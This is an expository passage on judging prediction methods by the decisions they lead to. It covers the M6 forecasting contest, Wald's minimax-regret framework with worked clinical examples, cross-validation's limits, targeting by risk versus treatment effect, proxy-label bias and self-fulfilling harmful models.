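A referee can ask competitors for decisions as well as predictions. In a road-gritting contest, each team would submit "grit" or "leave" for every hidden night, and the referee would add up the cost of salt and crashes. If users had different costs, teams could submit probabilities and the referee could apply several published thresholds to them. Researchers have built one benchmark around the decisions of farmers in India.

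*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that scored forecasts and decisions separately. Teams forecast the returns on 50 US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, and also said how they would invest in them. The contest had 12 four-week rounds, starting in March 2022, and $300,000 in prizes. Scoring used real market prices, so nobody could know the test answers in advance.

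For each investment, a team gave the probability that its return would be in the lowest fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on. The organisers used the ranked probability score, which resembles the Brier score but penalises a forecast less if it is only one group out:

$$\text{RPS} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}(F_j-O_j)^2$$

Here $F_j$ is the forecast probability that the return is in group $j$ or lower, and $O_j$ is 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and giving every group a probability of 20% scores 0.16 on average. The organisers judged portfolios by their information ratio, which is the return divided by its variability, and compared them with investing equally in all 100.

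Of the 163 teams in the full-year ranking, 38 beat the simple forecast and 47 beat the simple portfolio. Eleven did both, almost exactly the number expected if the two were unrelated (38/163 × 47 ≈ 11). Among the 138 teams that submitted forecasts of their own, the correlation between forecast and portfolio scores was 0.04.

Makridakis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 between teams' results in the two contests among the top 20% of teams, but only 0.12 among the top 5%. These groups are small, and the organisers selected them by averaging each team's ranks in both contests. Selecting teams this way changes the correlation between the two results, so the 0.7 is weak evidence of a link.

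One reason for the disconnect is that many teams didn't base their investments closely on their forecasts. The organisers worked out which forecasts would have justified each portfolio, and these had an average correlation of only 0.32 with the forecasts the team submitted. Forecasting and investing had separate prizes, so a team could concentrate on one and neglect the other. The organisers list this among the contest's limitations.

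To see what the forecasts could have achieved, they built new portfolios from them using a model of how the investments' prices move together. They then grouped the results by how well each team's ranking of the investments had matched the actual returns in that round:

| Correlation between predicted and actual ranking | Information ratio, team's portfolio | Information ratio, rebuilt portfolio |
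|---|---|---|
| −0.24 | −1.4 | −3.2 |
| −0.08 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.08 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.22 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

Rebuilding the portfolios raised the information ratio when the forecasts were good and lowered it when they were bad. The rebuilt portfolios also took far less risk, so gains and losses were smaller. In the best group the median return fell from 16.5% to 3.7%, and in the worst group the median loss shrank from 12.4% to 3.9%. When the organisers rebuilt the portfolios with more risk, though still less than the teams had taken, the best group's return rose to 25.4% and the worst group's loss grew to 20.9%. A team with poor forecasts would then have been better off not following them closely. But the organisers formed these groups after seeing the returns, so no team could have known which group it would be in.

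The teams' own portfolios also did better in rounds when their rankings were more accurate, which seems to conflict with the correlation of 0.04. Luck in a single round could explain part of this, since it affects both the ranking and the portfolio. The ranked probability score may explain some of the rest, because it also penalises overconfidence, which was common even among the 38 teams that beat the simple forecast. A team that ranked the investments correctly but exaggerated its probabilities could choose a good portfolio and still get a poor forecasting score.

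Rebuilding raised the average information ratio of the ten best forecasters from 0.23 to 0.87, although their median rose only from 0.37 to 0.50. It lowered the average for the ten best investors from 2.05 to 0.65. The investors' forecasts therefore don't explain their success, and the organisers suspect some of it was luck.

Scoring decisions doesn't remove luck, and a year is a short time to judge an investor. Three teams beat the simple forecast in all 12 rounds, but none beat the simple portfolio in all 12. A future contest could announce a decision rule in advance and apply it to everyone's forecasts, while also scoring the teams' own decisions. If a team did well under the common rule but badly with its own portfolio, the organisers would know that its forecasts were useful but it had invested badly.

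## Testing across possible samples and populations

Dominitz and Manski want researchers to judge a prediction method across all the samples and populations that the decision maker considers possible, rather than rely on cross-validation and prediction contests. The statistician Bradley Efron wrote in 2020 that contests are no substitute for a "so-far nonexistent theory of optimal prediction". Dominitz and Manski reply that Abraham Wald developed such a theory between 1939 and 1950.

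### Wald's framework

Wald's **statistical decision theory** starts with a list of the **states of nature** that the decision maker considers possible. In a prediction problem, each state consists of the population that generates the training data and the population the predictions are for, which may differ.

The decision maker then compares rules. A rule $r$ assigns an action to every sample $D$ that she might see. "Fit a model, then treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%" is a rule, and so is "treat everyone". If $L(a,s)$ is the average loss from action $a$ in state $s$, the expected loss of a rule in that state is

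$$R(r,s) = E_s\big[L(r(D),s)\big]$$

where $E_s$ is the average over all the samples that state $s$ could produce. She can discard any rule that another rule matches in every state and beats in at least one. This usually leaves many rules, each better than the others in some states, so she needs a criterion for choosing among them.

The **Bayes** criterion gives each state a probability $\pi(s)$ and minimises the average:

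$$\min_r \sum_s \pi(s)\,R(r,s)$$

The **minimax** criterion needs no probabilities. It selects the rule with the smallest expected loss in its own worst state:

$$\min_r \max_s R(r,s)$$

The **minimax-regret** criterion, which Leonard Savage suggested in 1951, first subtracts the loss that even someone who knew the state would suffer:

$$\min_r \max_s \Big[R(r,s) - \min_a L(a,s)\Big]$$

Dominitz and Manski prefer this last criterion, because a rule with a small maximum regret is close to the best possible in every state on the list.

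With only two actions, as in the gritting example, the expected regret in any state is the chance of making the wrong choice times how much worse that choice is than the right one, since the right choice has no regret.

### Ten patients

Manski applies the framework to the choice between surveillance and aggressive treatment. As before, welfare under surveillance is 1 for a healthy person and 0 for an ill person. Suppose welfare under treatment is 0.7 for everyone, so treatment is better when the risk of illness is above 30%. The clinician doesn't know the risk, but she has records of 10 similar patients drawn at random. She takes the share who were ill as the true risk, so she treats new patients if 4 or more of the 10 were ill.

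Dominitz and Manski give three steps for finding the maximum regret of such a rule:

1. Choose a grid of states, which here are possible values of the true risk.
2. For each one, multiply the chance of a wrong choice by its cost.
3. Take the largest result.

In larger problems, the analyst estimates the chance of a wrong choice by simulating many samples. Here the binomial formula gives it exactly:

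| True risk | Wrong choice | Chance of making it | Cost | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Treat | 1.3% | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| 20% | Treat | 12.1% | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| 31% | Don't treat | 62.3% | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 40% | Don't treat | 38.2% | 0.10 | 0.038 |
| 45% | Don't treat | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.040 |
| 50% | Don't treat | 17.2% | 0.20 | 0.034 |
| 60% | Don't treat | 5.5% | 0.30 | 0.016 |

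On a finer grid, the maximum regret is 0.040, which occurs when the true risk is about 43%. The rule is wrong most often when the true risk is just above the threshold, where a wrong choice loses little. At a true risk of 31%, it is wrong more than half the time, but its regret is less than a sixth of the maximum.

The clinician can compare other rules in the same way:

| Rule | Maximum regret |
|---|---|
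| Never treat | 0.70 |
| Treat everyone | 0.30 |
| Treat if 4 or more were ill | 0.040 |
| Treat if 3 or more were ill | 0.032 |
| Treat if 4 or more were ill, and 64% of the time if exactly 3 were | 0.025 |

With ten records, the maximum regret falls from 0.30 to 0.040. Lowering the cutoff from 4 to 3 reduces it further, because the original rule's largest regrets come from leaving people untreated. The last rule balances the two kinds of mistake, and no other rule has a lower maximum regret.

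The other criteria lead to different choices. A Bayesian who considers every risk from 0% to 100% equally plausible would estimate a risk of 4/12, or 33%, after seeing 3 of ten patients ill, so she would treat at 3 or more. Another Bayesian might believe the illness is rare, with as much confidence as if she had already seen ten patients and only one had been ill. She would treat only if 6 or more of the new ten were ill. The minimax choice is to treat everyone, because that guarantees a welfare of 0.7 in every state.

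The best estimate by squared error doesn't always lead to good decisions here either. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, describes a result that Hodges and Lehmann proved in 1950. With $n$ records and no other information, the estimate of a risk with the smallest worst-case squared error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\times\text{share ill} + \tfrac{1}{2}}{\sqrt{n}+1}$$

This pulls every estimate towards 50%, so it gives 12% even if none of the 10 patients was ill. Suppose treatment has milder side effects and leaves people at 0.9, so the threshold for treating is 10%. A clinician using this estimate would treat everyone, whatever the records showed, and her maximum regret would be 0.1. If she used the simple share of patients who were ill, it would be 0.038.

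### Patients who differ from the sample

So far, the 10 patients have come from the same population as the people the clinician will treat. Suppose they came from another hospital, where the risk might be different. Without some assumption about how different the risk could be, she can't learn anything about her own patients from the records.

Manski uses a **bounded-variation** assumption, which limits the difference. If $p$ is the risk among her patients and $p_1$ the risk among the patients in the records, a simple version is

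$$|p - p_1| \le \lambda$$

The loss from a wrong choice depends on $p$, the risk among the clinician's patients, and the chance of making that choice depends on $p_1$, the risk in the records. A state of nature is now a pair of risks, so she has to search over both. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the worst pair is a risk of about 47% among her patients and 37% in the records. She then fails to treat in 46% of samples, with a loss of 0.17 each time, so her regret is 0.078, almost twice the earlier maximum.

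The table shows the maximum regret of treating when more than 30% of the patients in the records were ill:

| Largest difference in risk ($\lambda$) | 10 records | 100 records | Unlimited records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.028 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.078 | 0.057 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.2 |

More data eventually removes the regret if the records and the clinician's patients come from the same population. If the populations can differ, the maximum regret approaches $\lambda$ and can even rise as records accumulate. Suppose the risk is just under 30% in the records but almost 40% among her patients, so that treating them is the right choice. With 100 records, chance leads her to treat in nearly half of samples, but with unlimited records she never treats.

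Chance helps here because it stops her from making the same mistake every time. Manski shows that deliberate randomness can do the same for someone with no data. In this example, treating everyone has a maximum regret of 0.3, but treating with 70% probability reduces it to 0.21.

Knowing the direction of the difference also helps. Suppose the risk for the clinician's patients might be up to 10 percentage points higher than for those in the records, but is never lower. Treating at 4 or more ill patients out of 10 still has a maximum regret of 0.078. Treating at 3 or more lowers it to 0.040, the same as the original rule had when the populations did not differ.

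An analyst often has a few records from the right population and many from a similar one. Manski gives the example of immune thrombocytopenia, a disease that lowers the platelet count. Emergency doctors have to judge whether a patient's bleeding is critical. In his illustration, a woman's chance of a critical bleed is between 20% and 60%, and the chance for similar men is within 10 percentage points of hers. The threshold for aggressive treatment is 40%.

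| Records | Maximum regret, women only | Men and women weighted equally | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 women, 10 men | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| 10 women, 30 men | 0.040 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| 5 women, 15 men | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.034 |

The best weightings count each woman roughly three to ten times as much as each man. With 10 women, adding 20 more men helps only if the analyst gives the men less weight, because otherwise their records outweigh the women's. An analyst could not have found these weights by cross-validating on the pooled records, since that would measure performance for men and women together.

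### What cross-validation can and cannot replace

K-fold cross-validation tracks the average error over possible training sets, as Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani showed for linear models. Dominitz and Manski's claim that held-out tests can't yield lessons that generalise is therefore too strong for K-fold cross-validation. If the analyst averages decision loss instead of squared error, and the new cases come from the same population as the data, the average over possible training sets is almost exactly Wald's expected loss $R(r,s)$ in the true state.

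In the clinician's table, cross-validation therefore estimates the rule's loss in the row for the true state, without identifying that state. It doesn't estimate regret, which also depends on the loss from the best action, and she could calculate that loss only if she knew the true risk. But two rules' losses differ by the same amount as their regrets, so cross-validation can still rank rules in the true state.

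Cross-validation can't measure how a rule would perform in any state other than the one that generated the data. If the population is stable and the clinician has thousands of records, this matters little, because the data leave only a narrow range of plausible risks. With 10 records, many states remain plausible and the cross-validated loss is very uncertain. If the new patients may come from a different population, many states remain plausible even with unlimited records.

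Cross-validation can also be part of a rule, for example to choose how strongly to penalise a model's coefficients. Dominitz and Manski recommend judging this use by the maximum regret of the resulting decisions. The analyst would simulate samples from each state, run the whole procedure, including the cross-validation, on each sample, and record how often it led to the wrong treatment.

### Objections

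The most practical objection to Wald's approach to prediction is the amount of computing it requires. Finding the best rule takes three nested calculations: averaging over samples, finding the worst state, and comparing all the rules. In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo recommended the approach, but warned that it would involve "heavy algebra" and turned to something simpler.

Computers have made this kind of testing easy for small problems. In the example of men and women, Manski used a grid of 2,500 states and simulated 20,000 samples in each, or 50 million samples for every weighting. Simulating that many samples is feasible when fitting the model means taking a weighted average. If a model takes an hour to fit, one computer would need more than 11 years to test it on 1,000 samples from each of only 100 states, compared with ten hours for ten-fold cross-validation.

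Dominitz and Manski accept that the method isn't yet practical for models with many inputs, and they call on researchers to extend it. They add that an analyst doesn't have to find the best possible rule, because evaluating a few simple ones can be enough. General formulas are a poor substitute for the calculation. Manski derives an upper bound on maximum regret that holds for any sample size, but for the 10 patients this bound is about 0.41, ten times the true maximum.

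The decision maker must also choose which states to include, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. If the clinician rules out risks above 35%, the maximum regret of her original rule falls to 0.026. But if the true risk is 45%, her regret will be 0.040, above the maximum she calculated. Manski accepts that the choice is subjective. He advises listing every state the decision maker believes possible and judging a simplified model by how its decisions perform across all of them, including states in which the model is wrong.

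This is hardest when a model has many inputs. Twenty yes/no questions divide patients into more than a million types, so most datasets contain no one exactly like the next patient. Every prediction then depends on an assumption about how different types are related. Dominitz and Manski discuss the assumption that the true relationship is a chain of simpler functions, each with only a few inputs. Researchers have used it to explain the success of deep neural networks. Dominitz and Manski find the idea intriguing but aren't sure that real problems have this structure. Wald's framework requires the analyst to state such an assumption, so that others can dispute it. Cross-validation doesn't require this, though it can test the assumption on the population that supplied the data.

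Another objection is that the minimax criterion is too pessimistic, or "ultrapessimistic", as Savage called it. In the clinician's problem, it would select treating everyone even if a million records showed a risk of 1%, because any rule that sometimes leaves people untreated has an expected welfare below 0.7 in some state, however unlikely the data make that state.

Minimax regret usually avoids this. Manski gives the example of a randomised trial that compares two treatments, with 145 patients on each and no prior knowledge of how well either works. Choosing whichever treatment had more successes minimises maximum regret, at 0.01. Adopting the new treatment only if it passes a standard 5% significance test has a maximum regret of 0.05, because the test tightly limits the chance of adopting a worse treatment and so raises the chance of rejecting a better one. But minimax regret gives full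 weight to the worst state, even if the decision maker thinks that state very unlikely, so someone who can defend a set of probabilities has good reason to prefer the Bayes criterion.

Some Bayesians also object to averaging over samples that never occurred. If 8 of the clinician's 10 patients were ill, she can be almost certain that treatment is right, and the maximum regret of 0.040 doesn't measure how sure she should be. James Berger, a prominent Bayesian, wrote that averaging over possible data seems "rather bizarre" once the data are known. Manski replies that people must think about possible samples when they plan a study, and that many decision makers can't give credible probabilities for the states. His reply justifies using maximum regret to choose a rule or a sample size in advance, but it is less convincing for a clinician who already has her data and a reasonable idea of how common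 the illness is.

A more technical objection, which Herman Chernoff raised in 1954, is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the minimax-regret choice. In this invented example, the numbers are losses:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Maximum regret without drug C | Maximum regret with drug C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 2 | 6 | 5 | **5** |
| Drug B | 6 | 1 | **4** | 6 |
| Drug C | 0 | 20 | – | 19 |

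Without drug C, the criterion selects drug B. Drug C is a terrible choice, but it is the best one in state 1, so adding it increases the regret of the other two drugs there and the criterion switches to drug A. Chernoff thought no reasonable criterion should behave like this. Manski answers that what matters is the effect on welfare, and that when the minimax-regret choice is unique, no other option does at least as well in every state and better in some. This defends the criterion against the charge that it is wasteful, but a committee could still change the outcome by adding a drug to the list. The problem can't arise when the only options are to treat or not to treat.

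### The heart-attack study

Dominitz and Manski discuss *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) in detail. The study examines how emergency doctors decide which patients to test for a blocked coronary artery. The test is invasive and expensive, but missing a blockage can be fatal.

They used records of almost 250,000 emergency visits, with more than 16,000 pieces of information about each patient. They fitted two kinds of model separately to tested and untested patients, tuned all four models by five-fold cross-validation on 70% of the data, and used another 5% to combine them into one prediction. In the remaining 25%, they looked for two apparent mistakes: testing patients with a low predicted risk, who turned out to have no blockage, and failing to test patients with a high predicted risk, who later had a serious heart problem.

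Dominitz and Manski object that this kind of validation has no theoretical foundation. It doesn't show how the procedure would perform with other training samples or in other states of nature. They admit that Wald's method is not yet feasible for a problem of this size, and they don't identify any wrong conclusion in the study. The study also avoids one fault of many accuracy tests by examining doctors' decisions and what happened to the patients afterwards.

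The choice of states matters most for the untested patients. Nobody knows how many of them had a blockage, and doctors may have left them untested because of something that isn't in the records, such as how ill they looked. A tested and an untested patient with identical records could therefore have different risks. More held-out visits wouldn't remove this doubt, but an analyst could examine it with a bounded-variation assumption. For example, they could assume that an untested patient's chance of a blockage is at most 5 percentage points below that of a tested patient with the same record, and check whether testing more people would still be worthwhile. Repeating this with larger differences would show how much doctors would have to know beyond the records for their decisions to be right.

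### Evidence from real differences between populations

Researchers can sometimes collect data from many real populations instead of imagining possible ones. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, did this for choices about risk. They gathered results from 44 groups of people who had said what guaranteed sum they would find as attractive as a given lottery.

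They compared economic models with "black-box" methods, which can fit almost any pattern without a theory of the subject. The economic models were expected utility, in which people weight the usefulness of each prize by its probability, and prospect theory, which also allows people to give small and large probabilities more or less weight than they warrant. The black-box methods were random forests and kernel regression, which predicts from similar cases.

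In ten-fold cross-validation within each group, both black boxes beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The differences were small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's. Andrews and colleagues then fitted each model to one group and tested it on another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs of groups. The 95th percentile of these errors was about twice as high for the black boxes as for the economic models. The random forest's error was sometimes much higher than prospect theory's, but rarely much lower.

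The black boxes had trouble with new lotteries rather than new people, although the usual explanation would be that they had learned quirks of the people in their training data. Andrews and colleagues tested that explanation using 30 groups from different countries who had seen almost the same lotteries. When they trained the models on one country and tested them on another, the black boxes and the economic models had almost identical errors. When they trained on one lottery and tested on another, the economic models were much better.

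For example, suppose the training data show only that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Both expected utility and a decision tree can fit this perfectly. A new lottery pays $20 with 10% probability and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility predicts about $10.80, because it relates a lottery's value to its prizes and probabilities. The tree was trained on only one value, so it predicts $3, although the lottery can't pay less than $10.

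Andrews and colleagues also found that the black boxes made worse predictions for other groups with settings chosen by cross-validation within the training group than with the software's defaults. This supports Dominitz and Manski's concern more directly than their theoretical argument does, because the cross-validation was sound and still selected the wrong settings for other groups.

Simple models may not always transfer better. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained on three groups instead of one, and it might disappear with enough variety in the training data. They measured squared error, so the study doesn't show how much anyone would lose by acting on the worse predictions.

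A hospital group could apply the same method to decision loss by fitting a model at each hospital and calculating the loss from using it at each of the others. Andrews and colleagues' formula then gives a probability of at least $(n-1)/(n+1)$ that the loss at a new hospital will be no larger than the largest loss among the $n$ existing ones, if the new hospital is as likely to resemble any of them as they are to resemble each other. This guaranteed probability is only 67% with five hospitals and reaches 95% with 39.

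## Risk, the effect of acting, and limited capacity

A model could predict perfectly at every new hospital and still lead to poor decisions. The decision may depend on something other than the outcome the model predicts. Acting on the prediction may also change the outcome, sometimes in a way that makes a harmful model look more accurate. And where a service can help only a few people, adding places may do more good than improving the predictions.

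### Risk is not the same as benefit

Suppose a clinic has 200 patients with appointments next week and time to phone 100 of them with a reminder. The patients fall into two groups of 100, and a call never causes anyone to miss an appointment.

| | Miss the appointment without a call | Miss it after a call | Appointments saved by phoning the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Group B | 40 | 20 | 20 |

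A risk model would correctly rank group A first, and phoning that group would save 5 appointments. Phoning group B would save 20, and phoning 100 patients at random would save 12 or 13. Even a perfect forecast of which 120 patients will miss their appointments without a call wouldn't show which 25 of them would come if called.

In symbols, let $Y(1)$ be what happens to a person if the clinic acts and $Y(0)$ what happens if it doesn't. Risk depends only on $Y(0)$, while the effect of acting on people with features $x$ is

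$$\tau(x) = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid x]$$

The doctor choosing between surveillance and treatment could rely on risk because treatment didn't change whether her patient was ill, and she knew how much treatment helped in either case. A reminder, however, changes the outcome that the model predicts.

Ranking people by risk still works if the effect grows with risk. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks at every level of risk, it prevents 10 among 100 people with a 40% risk and 1 among 100 people with a 4% risk.

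Risk is also much easier to predict and check than the effect of a call. An analyst can test a risk model on held-out records of patients whom nobody phoned, because those records show who missed their appointments, but no record shows what the same patient would have done both with and without a call.

### An experiment with reminders

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (*Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, 2024) compared the two ways of choosing people using data on over 53,000 students at the City University of New York. US students must renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the university and the organisation ideas42 sent extra texts and emails to randomly chosen students who hadn't yet renewed. The share who filed by the priority deadline rose by 6.4 percentage points in 2017, from 37% to 43%, and by 12.1 points in 2018.

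The researchers then estimated what would have happened in 2017 if the university had nudged only half of the students. The table includes some figures worked out from their results:

| Students nudged | Filed by the deadline | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% | 0 |
| The half least likely to file | about 38.5% | under a third |
| A random half | about 40% | half |
| The half with the largest effects, according to a causal forest | 41.2% | 68% |
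| The half with the largest effects, according to a simpler model | about 41.7% | 75% |
| Everyone | about 43% | all |

Nudging the students who seemed to need it most was worse than choosing at random. The reminders didn't appear to put anyone off filing, so the only harm was that other students would have benefited more from them. Athey and colleagues think a weak nudge works best on people who are already close to filing. Nudging the half most likely to file did well, although the university could hardly have known in advance that it would.

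A causal forest groups similar students in thousands of different ways and, within each group, compares those who were sent a reminder with those who weren't. The simpler, hybrid model uses machine learning to predict each student's chance of filing without a reminder, then assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of filing by the same number. If that number were 1.35, a reminder would raise a 5% chance to 6.6%, a 50% chance to 57% and a 95% chance to 96%. The model therefore gives priority to students whose chance of filing without a reminder is near 50%.

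The simpler model probably did better because it estimates only one effect instead of thousands, and effects are hard to estimate even with 25,000 students. But its lead is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for the two shares overlap (60% to 77% for the causal forest and 67% to 84% for the simpler model) and the researchers tried several models on the same data.

They could evaluate rules that nobody had used because the university had sent the reminders at random. The basic formula is

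$$\text{share filing under rule } \pi = E\left[\pi(X)\,\frac{T}{p}\,Y + (1-\pi(X))\,\frac{1-T}{1-p}\,Y\right]$$

Here $\pi(X)$ is 1 if the rule would send the student reminders, $T$ is 1 if the student got them, $p$ is the probability of getting them, and $Y$ is 1 if the student filed. When $p$ is one half, students whose actual treatment differs from the rule's choice get a weight of zero, and the others get a weight of two. The researchers used a less noisy version of this formula with ten-fold cross-validation. They could score a rule this way only because the reminders were assigned at random.

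### How far to trust risk as a guide

One experiment can't show how often risk is a misleading guide to who benefits from an intervention. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) looked at five randomised trials: grants to very poor families in India, a US job-training programme, a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and smaller classes in Tennessee schools.

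In most of the five trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more, though the evidence was weak. The job-training trial showed no trend. Choosing people by risk tended to do better than choosing at random, but the difference was within the margin of error every time. Choosing by estimated effect clearly beat choosing by risk only in the Tennessee trial. In most of the others, the researchers suspect they had too little data, or too little information about each person, to learn who benefits.

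They also simulated a much better model by letting it see some of the outcomes in advance. Choosing by effect then did far better than choosing by risk in all five trials. This result is more like an upper limit than a forecast, because outcomes depend partly on luck that no model could predict. An agency with no trial data can reasonably fall back on choosing by risk, but this can be worse than a lottery, as it was for the New York students.

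Some people would choose by risk even if it did less good overall, because they care more about those who are worst off. Sharma and Wilder calculated that, where choosing by effect worked at all, an agency would usually have to care at least 4.5 times as much about a person at the 75th percentile of risk as about one at the 25th to justify choosing by risk. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) similarly found that choosing households for cash transfers in Kenya only by how deprived they were was unattractive unless the planner had an extremely strong preference for redistribution.

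### Predicting the wrong outcome accurately

Analysts often train a model on a **proxy label**, an easily recorded outcome that stands in for the risk they care about.

Many US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and give them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used one that predicted the cost of each patient's care. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness, because unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on treating Black patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

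Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other, who finds it hard to get appointments, will cost $6,000. Ranking patients by a perfect forecast of costs would give the first patient priority. A test on held-out data wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would only compare predicted costs with actual costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing risk scores with separate measures of health.

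According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to predict a new label, which combined costs with the number of active chronic conditions and reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. The new label better reflects how ill a patient will be, but it still doesn't measure how much the extra help would benefit them.

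### When acting on a prediction makes it come true

The hypothetical hospital in the first section withdrew radiotherapy from cancer patients with a poor outlook, and its model then seemed to work better. To see how this can happen, suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones, and until now everyone has had radiotherapy.

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
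|---|---|---|
| Survive six months with radiotherapy | 70% | 50% |
| Survive six months without it | 70% | 30% |

The model learns from past records, so it correctly predicts survival of 70% and 50%. The hospital then treats only patients with a predicted survival above 60%, who are those with slow-growing tumours. Survival stays at 70% in that group but falls to 30% in the other, so 10 more patients in every 100 die within six months.

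When a model makes only two different predictions, the area under its ROC curve (AUC) is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Before the change, 35 of every 60 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 25 of every 40 patients who died had fast-growing ones, so the AUC was 0.60. After the change, both proportions were 35 of every 50, and the AUC was 0.70.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model **self-fulfilling** if its AUC stays the same or rises after people start to act on it. They prove that a model can be both self-fulfilling and harmful in a simple setting with the following conditions:

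- The model uses one yes/no feature, such as whether the tumour grows fast.
- The hospital used to treat everyone or nobody, and now treats only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome.
- The mix of patients stays the same, and neither group's outcome is certain.

If treatment does not make the predicted outcome less likely in either group, then giving it only to the group with the higher prediction maintains or widens the gap in outcomes between them, and the model is self-fulfilling. The model is harmful if the group that loses treatment would have benefited from it. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on past data, so good results at several outside hospitals do not rule out harm.

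The same reasoning shows what a change in AUC means in this setting:

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

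If a hospital begins treating people whom a model identifies as being at high risk of a heart attack, a fall in the model's AUC would therefore be a good sign. A hospital that withdrew the model because of the lower AUC would be giving up a model that worked.

This doesn't depend on extreme assumptions. In simulations with treatments that helped on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, and harm could occur even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. Doctors do reserve treatment for patients with a good outlook. Scores for small-cell lung cancer, for example, are meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment their doctors expect to be futile.

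The hospital's model is now miscalibrated, because it predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 30% survive. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if the decisions it changed had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That goes too far when treatment has other drawbacks. If the hospital had withdrawn radiotherapy only from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed the same and the model would have remained calibrated, but half of the patients would have avoided the side effects.

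Poor calibration after deployment shows that something changed, but not whether patients are better or worse off. Retraining can hide the harm. A model fitted to the new records would predict 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, pass a test on held-out patients, and seem to confirm that radiotherapy would be wasted on them.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from US and European medicines regulators on monitoring models after deployment focused on predictive performance. They recommend monitoring changes in who gets treatment and in patient outcomes, including in important subgroups. But comparing outcomes before and after deployment can also mislead, because a hospital may have hired more nurses or changed another policy in the same month.

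### More accuracy or more places

An agency might still have a better use for its money than improving its model, even if the model predicts the right quantity, the benefit to each person, and acting on the predictions has no unexpected effects.

*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) compares the two uses. Suppose the benefit of a service is normally distributed across people, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The predictions have a correlation of $\gamma$ with the benefits, so the share of the variance they explain (the $R^2$) is $\gamma^2$. The agency has places for a share $\alpha$ of the population and gives them to the people with the highest predictions.

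If it chose people at random, the total benefit per head of population would be $\alpha\mu$. Choosing by prediction adds a second term:

$$V = \alpha\mu + \gamma\,\sigma\,\phi(z)$$

Here $z$ is the point on a standard bell curve that a share $\alpha$ of people exceed, and $\phi(z)$ is the height of the curve there. Next, see how fast $V$ grows with each investment:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \alpha} = \mu + \gamma\,\sigma z \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial \gamma} = \sigma\,\phi(z)$$

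The first expression is the expected benefit to the next person in the queue. The second is small when places are scarce, because a better prediction changes only who gets the few places there are. Dividing the first by the second gives the **prediction-access ratio**. For small $\alpha$, $\phi(z)$ is close to $\alpha z$, so

$$\text{prediction-access ratio} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\gamma + \frac{\mu}{\sigma z}\right)$$

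This is at least $\gamma/\alpha$. The scarcer the places, the more an extra place is worth compared with extra accuracy.

For example, a school district has 1,000 pupils and 50 tutoring places. Tutoring raises a pupil's exam score by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the district's predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with the gains.

| | Total points gained |
|---|---|
| 50 places, pupils chosen at random | 250 |
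| 50 places, present predictions | 662 |
| 50 places, correlation raised from 0.40 to 0.41 | 673 |
| 60 places, present predictions | 776 |
| 50 places, perfect predictions | 1,281 |

Ten more places add 114 points, about 11 times as much as raising the correlation by 0.01. To gain as much from better predictions alone, the district would have to raise the correlation to 0.51, and so $R^2$ from 16% to 26%. Even perfect predictions would achieve no more than the present ones would with 108 places.

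The district needs to know what each option costs before it can use the ratio of 11 to justify buying places. If a place costs $500, ten places cost $5,000, and raising the correlation by 0.01 is the better buy only if it costs less than about $450. Perdomo also limits the argument to services that help most people who get them. For an invasive medical test, a better prediction can also spare the people the test would harm.

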